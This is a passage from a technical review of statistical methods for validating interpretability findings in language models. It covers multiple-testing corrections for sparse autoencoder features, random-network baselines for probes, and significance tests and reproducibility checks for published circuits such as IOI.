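2. Multiply each respondent's whole row by a random number and recalculate all the test statistics. Using one number for the whole row preserves the correlations between features.
3. Record the largest statistic, and repeat many times.
4. Accept only features whose real statistic is above the level that the largest one exceeded in 5% of the repeats.

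This controls the family-wise error rate. To find more effects, Carlson records the fifth-largest statistic instead of the largest. The researcher then tolerates up to four false positives, and the probability of five or more is guaranteed to be at most 5%.

| What half or a third of the respondents saw | Respondents | Features tested | Bonferroni | Bootstrap, none false | Bootstrap, up to four false |
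|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert account of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 97 | 106 | 162 |
| News articles about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| A tweet citing an article its writer had read first | 879 | 4,697 | not given | 5 | 15 |

Allowing for the correlations added nine features in the first experiment and none in the second. Tolerating a few false positives made a much larger difference. A reader can be fairly confident that at least 13 of the 17 features in the second experiment are real, but can't tell which ones.

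Carlson could check the first experiment against earlier work. In the expert account, pent-up consumer demand was to blame. The original researchers sorted the answers by hand and found that the account made respondents 37.8 percentage points more likely to mention pent-up demand the next day. A feature for words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" rose by nearly as much.

A statistically significant feature can still be useless. One of the three that passed the strict test in the second experiment was active on "a" or "an" before "result". Carlson has one language model describe each accepted feature and another use that description to predict whether the feature is active in held-out texts. None of the three descriptions reached Carlson's standard of 75% accuracy.

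If one feature responds to flattery and another is usually active alongside it, both have a real association with flattery, so no correction for multiple testing will remove the second. Researchers can instead test whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that have the same correlations as the originals but carry no extra information about the outcome.

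Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested which ones help predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive. A single regression included all 512 features and a copy of each. Each feature's score was the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A feature that adds nothing is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the number of very negative scores estimates how many of the very positive ones are due to chance. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure selected 129 features.

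The other 75% may include features with a real effect, although Enkhbayar concludes that they are noise or spurious correlations. In the 1,000-feature example, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure misses 31 features that have a real effect. In Enkhbayar's study, a feature can also fail because the regression gave its weight to a similar one. The paper calls the features with the most negative scores misleading, but about half of all useless features get negative scores by chance alone. The 10% guarantee is only approximate, because it assumes that the features are normally distributed, and autoencoder features are designed to be zero most of the time.

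### Explanation as hypothesis testing

An earlier attempt to apply these corrections to neural networks dealt with inputs rather than internal features. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) tested which words of a text or parts of a photograph mattered to a model's prediction, while controlling the false discovery rate.

Burns and colleagues first needed a null hypothesis that could be true. A network's output is a fixed function of its input, so changing any word will change the output at least slightly. The hypothesis that a word has no effect is therefore always false, and with enough precision every word would have a statistically significant effect. The same applies to switching off most internal features. The researchers instead tested whether the output was surprisingly high compared with the outputs for plausible replacements of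 the word.

In their more thorough method, a second model generates K replacements. If b of them give an output at least as high as the original, the p-value is

(1 + b) / (1 + K)

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then determines which words pass. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + K), so a strict correction requires a lot of computing. To reach the Bonferroni limit for 1,000 features, K must be at least 19,999, which takes about 20 million model runs for a single input.

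To save computation, their other method uses one replacement per word. As with knockoffs, it estimates how many of the large falls in the output are due to chance by counting the large rises. Both methods controlled false discoveries well in simulations where the important inputs were known. With a target of 20%, the false discovery rate was between 0% and 14% for the thorough method and between 1% and 21% for the one-replacement method. Power varied far more: with correlated inputs, the thorough method found up to 72% of the important inputs on a neural network, but none on a model whose output jumps when inputs cross a threshold.

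Burns and colleagues then applied the less compute-intensive method to a language model that classifies film reviews. They tested 95,518 words from 1,000 reviews at a target false discovery rate of 15% and selected about 4% of them, typically words like "terrible" and "wonderful". The theory guarantees the 15% rate only if the words are independent. If words are correlated within reviews but the reviews are independent, the bound is 15% times the number of words in the longest review. The average review had 96 words, so this bound is far above 100% and rules out nothing. The support for the method therefore comes from the simulations.

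On photographs, the method also made mistakes that no correction would catch. In a picture of an airship, it selected a patch of empty sky as important. The model that generated replacements had filled the patch with something unrealistic, and the classifier's confidence fell from 97% to 81%. The fall was real, but it showed that the classifier reacts to strange images, not that it had used the sky to recognise an airship. Burns and colleagues found the mistake by looking at the altered picture.

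### What a second sample adds

Suppose the researcher with 1,000 features can get a second sample as large as the first. The researcher could screen all the features on the first sample at the 0.05 threshold, test those that pass on the second, and keep those that are significant again in the same direction. Alternatively, the researcher could pool both samples, which raises the real effects to 4.2 standard errors, and apply a correction.

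| Use of two equal samples | Real features found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Screen on the first, replicate on the second | 36 | 1 |
| Pool and use Bonferroni | 29 | 0.05 |
| Pool and use Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 44 | 2 |

Replication finds more real features than Bonferroni only because it allows more false positives. If the researcher sets the limit for the pooled data to allow as many false positives as replication does, the pooled test finds 42 real features, compared with 36 for replication. Screening loses information because it rejects a real feature that narrowly fails on the first sample, even if the feature has a strong result on the second.

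Replication can still take less compute, because only about 90 of the 1,000 features pass the screen and need a second test. If each test means switching off a feature and running the model again, the second round takes about a tenth as much compute as the first. This advantage disappears when one run of the model records every feature at once.

Fresh data also give an unbiased estimate of the size of the effects. In the sample used to select the features, luck inflates the measured effects, as it inflates the best of many leaderboard scores. The seven features that pass Bonferroni in the single sample have a true effect of 3 standard errors, but their measured effects average about 4.6.

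Most importantly, a replication can expose errors that no statistical correction would catch. Suppose the 500 flattery prompts were longer than the others, so that features responding to length pass the test. Another researcher's prompts, without that difference in length, would reveal the mistake if they were analysed separately, but pooling the two sets could hide it. Other errors need different checks. For example, autoencoders trained on randomised networks can also produce features that seem meaningful.

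A researcher who can't collect more data can use sample splitting, which means forming hypotheses on one part of the data and testing them on the other. If the researcher splits the original 1,000-feature data in half and requires significance in both halves, about 16 real features and 1 false one pass, compared with 19 and 1 from applying Benjamini–Hochberg to all the data. Splitting therefore loses power if the hypotheses were already fixed. The loss is worth it when the hypotheses come from the search itself and nobody can count how many were considered.

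Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, rely on it for this reason. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts.
2. Use a regression that sets most weights to zero to select the 20 features that best predict the outcome.
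3. Have a language model read examples and describe each feature in words, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".
4. Have another language model mark which held-out texts fit each description, and test whether the marks predict the outcome there.

The last step tests the feature's description. A feature with a misleading description should fail this step even if it predicts the outcome, which makes the step stricter than Carlson's separate score for descriptions.

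Because the held-out texts played no part in the search, Movva and colleagues needed to correct only for the 20 final hypotheses for each dataset, with a Bonferroni limit of 0.0025. Testing all 4,096 autoencoder features for the US Congress speeches on the same data would have required a limit of about 0.00001. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches, 45 of 60 hypotheses passed. Three rival methods each proposed the same number of hypotheses, of which 20 to 24 passed per method.

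The two parts of the split data have to be independent. The same headline sometimes appeared in several experiments, so splitting the data by experiment would have put identical headlines in both parts. Movva and colleagues kept each headline in only one part, and they did the same with all excerpts from a given speech.

Even a clean split can't reveal a quirk that both parts of the data share. In the speeches, which date from 2005 to 2007, the strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Speeches with this phrase were 30 percentage points more likely to come from a Republican. The phrase is procedural, and Republicans then held the Senate majority and managed its schedule, so it probably reflects who was in charge more than what Republicans believe. Held-out speeches from the same Congress confirm the pattern, but speeches from a Senate with a Democratic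 majority would be a better test.

### Who decides which tests belong together

Every correction applies to a family, the set of tests corrected together. The researcher usually chooses the family, and this can matter more than which correction they use. Suppose the 1,000-feature search was one of 240, covering ten behaviours in each of 24 layers, all with the same share of real features. Bonferroni finds 7 real features per search if the researcher corrects each search separately, but fewer than one per search if all 240,000 tests form one family.

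Benjamini–Hochberg is steadier in this case. Its limit depends on the share of features that pass, so merging 240 similar searches leaves the results about the same. But this also means that whether a feature passes depends on the other features tested with it. In the list of six p-values, E failed with 0.044. If the researcher adds four features with obvious effects (p-values below 0.001), E becomes ninth of ten, its limit rises to 0.045, and it passes with the same p-value. A researcher could use this to get a doubtful feature accepted by testing it alongside a few obvious ones.

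The most defensible rule is to base the family of tests on the claim. If the claim is that some feature of the model responds to flattery, the family includes tests of every feature, layer and set of prompts that could have supported it. If an earlier study had already named the feature, one test is enough.

Researchers may also test fewer features, as long as they don't use the outcome to choose them. Enkhbayar's selection of the 512 most active features meets this condition because it ignored whether the sentences were positive, though the result doesn't cover the other 32,256. In one analysis, an earlier version of Carlson's paper dropped half the features to remove those for grammar and other generalities. Carlson noted that researchers should ideally preregister such a filter.

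The choice of autoencoder also determines the family. Carlson argues that the framework leaves researchers few choices, and that trying many autoencoders is unlikely to produce a desired result because different ones learn similar features. The two versions of the paper allow a small check, since they use different autoencoders to analyse the same tweet experiment. The earlier version tested 12,005 features and found 2 with the strict limit and 11 with the tolerant one. The later version tested 4,697, with fewer respondents, and found 5 and 15. Both lists consist mostly of features for articles and their credibility, so the broad conclusion held. Conclusions about individual features are less secure. The earlier list included a feature for words that express uncertainty, such as "might", and Carlson based an interpretation on it that does not appear in the later version's discussion of the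 experiment.

Trying another autoencoder takes about an hour on one rented processor, and an AI agent could try dozens before choosing a statistical correction. To prevent this, Carlson proposes that researchers state publicly, before the analysis, which autoencoder, language model, description method and filter they will use.

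## Explanations found in randomly initialised networks

To find out what a network has learned, researchers commonly leave the network unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the activity of one layer. The label might be whether a film review is positive. If the probe beats random guessing on reviews it didn't see in training, researchers often conclude that the network represents sentiment.

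A probe can also learn to classify the sentiment of reviews from the activity of an untrained network. Before its first layer, a language model turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Even if the embeddings are random, "terrible" gets the same list every time and "wonderful" gets a different one, so the average activity over a review is a rough record of which words it contains. Random layers scramble this record without erasing it, and the probe can learn to read sentiment from the scrambled version even though the network has learned nothing.

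*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Even when BERT had random weights, a simple probe of its activity predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance. Some of the main patterns in the random activity also correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. Those correlations resemble the active voxels in the dead salmon, and correcting for the number of tests should remove them. The correction can't remove the probe's success, because the usual null hypothesis, that the activity contains no information about sentiment, is false, and testing more reviews would only make the p-value smaller.

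### Random networks as the baseline

The paper therefore tests a different null hypothesis, that the trained network does no better than the same network with random weights:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Replace the network's weights with random ones and apply the whole method again, including training a new probe.
3. Do this B times, with new random weights each time.
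4. Calculate the p-value with the formula that Burns and colleagues used:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The two added 1s count the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). With 20 random networks this is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result is significant at the 0.05 threshold if the trained network beats all 20. With 100 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, and up to four of them can match the trained network before p rises above 0.05. The test doesn't require training another language model, so it is practical even for large ones.

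The choice of baseline can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Suppose a probe on a trained network classifies 70% of 1,000 sentences correctly, which is more than 12 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. If probes on randomly initialised networks average 68%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16 of 100 such networks will do at least as well, giving a p-value of about 0.17.

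According to the paper, "no dead salmon artifacts can remain" when the test randomises all the weights. This claim is slightly too strong, since an untrained network would still pass almost 5% of the time by luck.

### Three experiments

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Against a simple guess | Against random networks |
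|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers are better |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | Far better, even from the embeddings alone | The last layers are better |

At the 0.05 threshold, the sentiment result means that in every layer at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. The probe's accuracy may therefore depend little on BERT's training. A probe can identify the sentiment of many film reviews by detecting positive and negative words, and it can do this even on a random network.

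But the test may also have been too weak to detect a real gain from training. In the invented example with 70% accuracy, a trained network would need about 71.4% to pass, so training could add two points and usually go undetected. In the real experiment, which used 1,000 sentences, BERT's advantage over the random networks clearly grew towards the later layers, as expected if training had added something. The probe also received only the average activity over a sentence, which may blur what BERT computes about the sentence as a whole. Using more sentences would reduce the noise in each score. Adding random networks would help much less, because it mainly allows finer p-values. Neither the probe's accuracy nor the failed test is evidence of whether BERT learned to represent sentiment.

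The random networks did well at identifying parts of speech because the word itself often determines its part of speech. For example, "the" is an article wherever it appears. BERT beat the random networks by much less than it beat always guessing the most common part of speech. Layers that failed the test may still contain the information, but it isn't measurably easier to read from them than from random layers.

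The middle layers' results would also not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. BERT has 12 layers, so the correction would require a p-value of at most 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. With only 100 networks, no layer can pass, however large its lead. However, the result agrees with earlier studies, in which probes for parts of speech also worked best in the middle layers.

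The third experiment concerns a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. It measures R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe can predict. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only their layers had random weights. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The trained network's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than that, although the paper describes the trained layers' improvement as slight. A small gain can equal this many standard deviations because the random networks' scores hardly differed from one another.

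The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. To support this conclusion, the last layers need an R² above 0.45, not just above 0.38. A network whose layers passed the embeddings along unchanged would still have an R² of 0.45 at the end, so it would easily beat the random networks without computing anything about geography.

### What to randomise

Each kind of null network or null data answers its own question, so a researcher has to choose the one that matches the claim.

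| What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|
| All weights | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| All weights except the embeddings | Did the layers have to be trained, or are trained embeddings enough? |
| The weights of one block of layers | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| The labels, by shuffling them | Does the activity predict the real labels better than meaningless ones? |
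| The amount of training, by using an earlier checkpoint | When in training did the result appear? |
| The layer's activity, by a random rotation | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |

The traditional statistical test shuffles the labels. It catches a probe that has only memorised its examples, but a probe on random BERT would pass because it does predict sentiment. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports the same problem in networks trained to solve the equations of physics. Shuffling a physical quantity across points in space and time destroys its smoothness, but even an untrained network computes smooth functions, so every quantity passed the test by more than five standard deviations.

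*PhysSAE* compares each network with five untrained networks and at least 15 trained on other equations. Including the trained networks makes the test stricter, because a feature that would appear in any trained physics network no longer counts as a discovery about the one being studied.

A random rotation takes almost no compute. It is useless for testing a linear probe, which can undo the rotation and get the same score, but it is more useful for testing a claim that a particular neuron represents a particular concept.

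### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The most widely discussed result of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity down into features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each model. The first version had the weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word's embedding, so that a word never had the same embedding twice.

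Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder much as Carlson did. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. Researchers call this automatic interpretability scoring.

Trained and randomised models had similar scores, both far from the control's. The autoencoders also reconstructed activity from randomised models roughly as well as activity from trained ones. The pattern persisted when Heap and colleagues varied the autoencoders' size and, for some models, gave them ten times as much training data.

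The features differed, however. In the randomised models, most were active on only one or a few words, regardless of layer. One was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and was automatically described as representing nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different words and still fitted their descriptions.

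Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over words by calculating its entropy, which is low when a feature is active on a single word. The average interpretability score hides the difference between single-word features and those active on many words, because "active on the word *tasks*" is an easy description to write and check.

Many readers made the same point when the paper appeared. Commenters in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* blamed the scoring method more than the autoencoders, and one was willing to bet that features from random networks would be "qualitatively much worse". They also pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023, and quoted a passage about it from *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report there that an autoencoder trained on a one-layer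 model with random weights found many single-word features. They could not make much sense of the other features, and concluded that training creates a richer structure than the text alone provides.

Heap and colleagues have since narrowed the claim in their paper, which was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the later version, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, they state that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than from random ones, but that average scores don't establish this. The narrower claim seems right, and it still matters in practice because researchers had been citing high average scores as evidence that their features were real.

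### Random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction in the model's activity that the feature stands for. The researchers either froze one of the two at random values or allowed the decoder's directions to move only a limited distance from a random start.

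Fully trained autoencoders scored only slightly higher than these baselines on automatic interpretability (0.90 against 0.87) and on predicting a concept from a single feature (0.72 against 0.69). They scored slightly lower on editing facts in the model (0.72 against 0.73).

The baseline that did best at editing and reconstruction is only partly random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which leaves up to 36% of each direction's squared length to be learned. Such a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, whereas two random directions in the main model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the decoder's directions were completely frozen, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and one type of autoencoder reconstructed only 58% of the activity's variance, down from 85%. These two measures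 can therefore distinguish a trained autoencoder from a truly random one. Predicting a concept from a single feature doesn't reliably distinguish them, since the frozen decoder matched the trained one at 0.70 in one setting. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

Other papers also test the measures themselves. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders for image models with an untrained one and with random activity. One measure scored the untrained autoencoder higher than the trained ones, while scores based on matching features to human labels clearly separated the trained autoencoders from the untrained one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the texts, the sampled examples, the wording of the descriptions and the model that writes them, and found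 that these choices account for most of the variation in automatic scores. A small difference in score between two autoencoders may therefore come from these choices.

### When several explanations fit perfectly

A finding that beats every random network could still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit the trained network equally well. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, meaning the available observations can't single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deeper cause of the field's unreliable results and illustrates it with a tiny network.

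The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X. A researcher wants to know which units produce the output. The standard method is to keep some units, set the others to 0, and check whether the output stays the same:

- Keeping only A gives the right output every time.
- Keeping only B gives the right output every time.
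- Keeping both gives the right output every time.
- Keeping neither gives the wrong output whenever X is 1.

Three explanations have a perfect score: unit A alone, unit B alone, and both units together. Neither more test inputs nor error bars can separate them, because each explanation is right on every input and its error rate is exactly zero. Researchers often prefer the smallest explanation that works, but here that rule rejects the only complete explanation, which includes both units, and leaves A and B tied. The paper proves that no rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged.

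Researchers can decide between the explanations with a different kind of experiment, in which they hold the input at 0, force one unit to 1, and compare the network's actual output with the output each explanation predicts.

| Input is 0 | No change | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only B matters" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Both matter" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

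Only the last explanation is right in every column. If some explanation fits the network exactly, adding experiments can shorten the list of perfect explanations but never lengthen it. It was obvious which experiments to add in this example, but in a large network, backup pathways may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

Some researchers object that a network runs one particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can identify it. The paper doesn't dispute this, but argues that identifying that algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. When the evidence fits several explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them rather than only the one the software happened to return.

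Sparse autoencoders have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. This weakens Carlson's argument that trying many autoencoders makes little difference because they learn similar features.

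Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the features that don't recur. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and counted a feature as recurring if another autoencoder had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders, though most features recurred either nearly always or almost never. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often.

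The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the model's activity in every run, so they weren't pure noise. Different sets of features can describe the same region, just as any two perpendicular axes fully describe a flat surface and no pair is inherently better than another. An autoencoder's seed affects which set it learns. In a simulation with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that autoencoders can find the right region without finding the individual features inside it.

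## Testing and re-running claims about circuits

Researchers can check every explanation of a network with two units. In a language model, they usually look for one explanation of a behaviour, called a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit, which performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Some of these heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

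Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means replacing the output of some components with something uninformative and seeing what the model can still do. The simplest replacement is zero, but later components may depend on a typical value that isn't zero. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences about three different people. The average still carries the information that a name belongs in a given position, but not which name. Another option, resampling, inserts the component's activity from a different sentence.

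Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly the model favoured "Mary" over "John". The full model averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The circuit averaged 3.10, which is 0.46 lower and 87% of the full model's score.

A faithful circuit can still leave out components that matter. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the heads that normally copy the name, the preference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was also faithful, within 0.1 of the full model. They then searched for heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst set left a gap of 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the whole preference, so even the 26-head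 circuit is incomplete.

### Three strict tests

The 87% figure is hard to judge without a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria for a circuit into significance tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two are synthetic circuits from networks that researchers had compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four come from trained models. The IOI and greater-than circuits are from GPT-2 small, and the greater-than circuit completes "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The induction and docstring circuits are from much smaller models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code.

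The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each example. If the circuit is as good as the model, each should score higher on about half the examples. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher on between 40% and 60% of them.

For the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and keep the rest of the model. The null hypothesis is that the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's, as they should be if the circuit alone performs the task. The test measures the association between the two sets of scores, then shuffles one set among the examples many times and measures the association again after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a stronger association than the real data.

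The minimality test looks for unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues remove one connection from the circuit and measure how much the scores change. To learn how much removing an irrelevant connection would change them, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections, and repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times. The null hypothesis for each real connection is that removing it changes the scores more than removing at least 90% of the randomly added ones. If the test rejects this for even one connection, the circuit isn't minimal. Because they run the test once per connection, they apply the Bonferroni correction. The IOI circuit has 963 connections in their setup, so the significance threshold for each is 0.05/963, or about 0.00005.

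| Circuit | Equivalence (how often the circuit wins) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass by design | Pass (p = 1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (p = 0.669) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (p = 0.000) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Unclear |

The caption of the paper's results table wrongly says that a tick means the null hypothesis was rejected, which would reverse these results. Induction has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, which is far too high to reject the null hypothesis. The paper's appendix states that retaining the null hypothesis counts as passing.

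It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test, because the paper contradicts itself. It passes according to the main text, but according to the appendix, only the induction and synthetic circuits pass, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections differ significantly from random ones. The equivalence test can't be applied to the synthetic circuits because they score exactly the same as their models, so neither ever outperforms the other.

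### A null hypothesis that favours the circuit

The null hypothesis in these three tests is that the circuit has the ideal property, whereas in most of the tests described so far it is that nothing interesting is going on. A circuit therefore passes unless the data show that it is flawed, so a small sample makes it more likely to pass.

Whether a circuit passes the equivalence test depends partly on the number of examples. A circuit that beats its model on 2 of 10 examples passes, with p = 0.18, but at the same win rate over 100 examples it fails, with p below 0.001. With only five examples no circuit can fail, because even one that loses all five gets p = 0.09.

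The induction circuit was the only circuit from a trained model that passed the independence test, but its dataset has 40 text sequences, so the test may have had too little power to find a remaining association. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study false negatives for the equivalence and independence tests.

The Bonferroni correction also makes the circuit more likely to pass, because it sets a stricter threshold for declaring a connection unnecessary. The effect is small in the IOI test, which used 10,000 random connections. To avoid being flagged as unnecessary, a connection must matter more than about 89.5% of the random ones without the correction, and about 88.8% with it.

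Large samples create the opposite problem, because the independence test has no tolerance. With enough data, a circuit will fail if the rest of the model retains even a trace of relevant information. The size of the departure is more informative than whether the circuit passes. The IOI and induction circuits both fail, but the IOI circuit's 24% win rate is much closer to the ideal than the induction circuit's 3%. Even the win rate ignores margins, so a circuit that scores slightly lower than its model on every example has a win rate of zero.

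A researcher who wants to claim equivalence can reverse the test, making the null hypothesis that the win rate lies outside the 40–60% range. The circuit then passes only if the data reject that hypothesis. If the true win rate is 50%, the test needs about 210 examples to give the circuit an 80% chance of passing at the 0.05 threshold.

Removing connections one at a time can also mislead. If two connections do the same job, removing either changes little, so the minimality test can flag both as unnecessary even though the circuit needs one of them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the reverse case, where removing any single component breaks the circuit but removing several together does not. This could happen if one component cancels another. Shi and colleagues partly addressed the problem by removing many connections together, starting with those that mattered least.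 They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness, so both circuits do contain surplus connections.

### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also ask an easier question, whether the circuit is better than a random one. They draw 100 random circuits and test whether the published circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of them. Here the null hypothesis is that it isn't, so passing requires evidence in the circuit's favor. At the 0.05 threshold, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

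The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. The faithfulness of these four circuits is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But the test is easy to pass, because a random circuit can easily miss something essential, even with 90% of the connections. A circuit can pass while including many unnecessary connections.

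The researchers also found that removing any of the four circuits damaged the model more than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. When they drew the random circuits from the whole model, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random one. For IOI and greater-than, replacing the circuit's activity with activity from an altered sentence did more damage than replacing the entire model's activity in the same way. This did not happen when they set activity to zero instead. The damage from ablation therefore depends on the replacement activity as well as on the circuit.

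### Repeating the search

Shi and colleagues tested circuits that others had already found, whereas Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search to see whether it would return the same circuit. They used fast methods that estimate how much the output would change if a connection were ablated, based on gradients (the output's sensitivity to small changes). These methods average the estimates over a set of examples and keep the most important connections. The experiments covered three tasks, including IOI and greater-than, in GPT-2 small and two billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

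To simulate random variation in the choice of examples, they resampled each dataset 100 times and ran the whole search on each version. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The third column below shows the average overlap converted to the share of connections that two circuits of equal size would have in common.

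| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Connections in common | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples resampled from one dataset | 0.561 | 72% | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 88% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 15% |

Resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than collecting a new one. This is strange because resampling is meant to imitate the variation between fresh datasets of the same size, so the two should change the circuits by similar amounts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust, but some other difference between the experiments may explain the gap. For example, the paraphrasing experiment left out one of the three tasks.

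Part of the instability comes from the model. When the researchers calculated each connection's effect exactly, it still varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about half its average. The fast estimates were noisier, with a standard deviation often larger than the average. Even if the standard deviation equals the average, averaging over 100 examples would reduce it to a tenth of that size, so the strongest connections should survive most searches. Connections near the cut-off are likely to appear in some searches and not others, and the Jaccard index gives them the same weight as the rest. Méloux and colleagues accept that a measure weighted by importance might reveal a stable core.

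Changing the settings had a larger effect. Seven versions of the search were compared on the greater-than task with one Llama model. Six of the resulting circuits were about equally faithful, each giving a different answer from the full model on about 20% of examples. Yet one of these six had 28 connections, another had 10, and the two shared only three.

On the other two tasks, the circuits from this model disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of examples. These searches had hardly found a working circuit, and there is little reason to expect two failed searches to find similar circuits. The search method may be part of the problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared one of these fast methods with ACDC, a slower one that actually ablates each connection and keeps it if the output changes enough. In the larger models tested, the fast method's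 circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. The instability figures therefore apply to the fast methods, and a more careful search may give more stable results.

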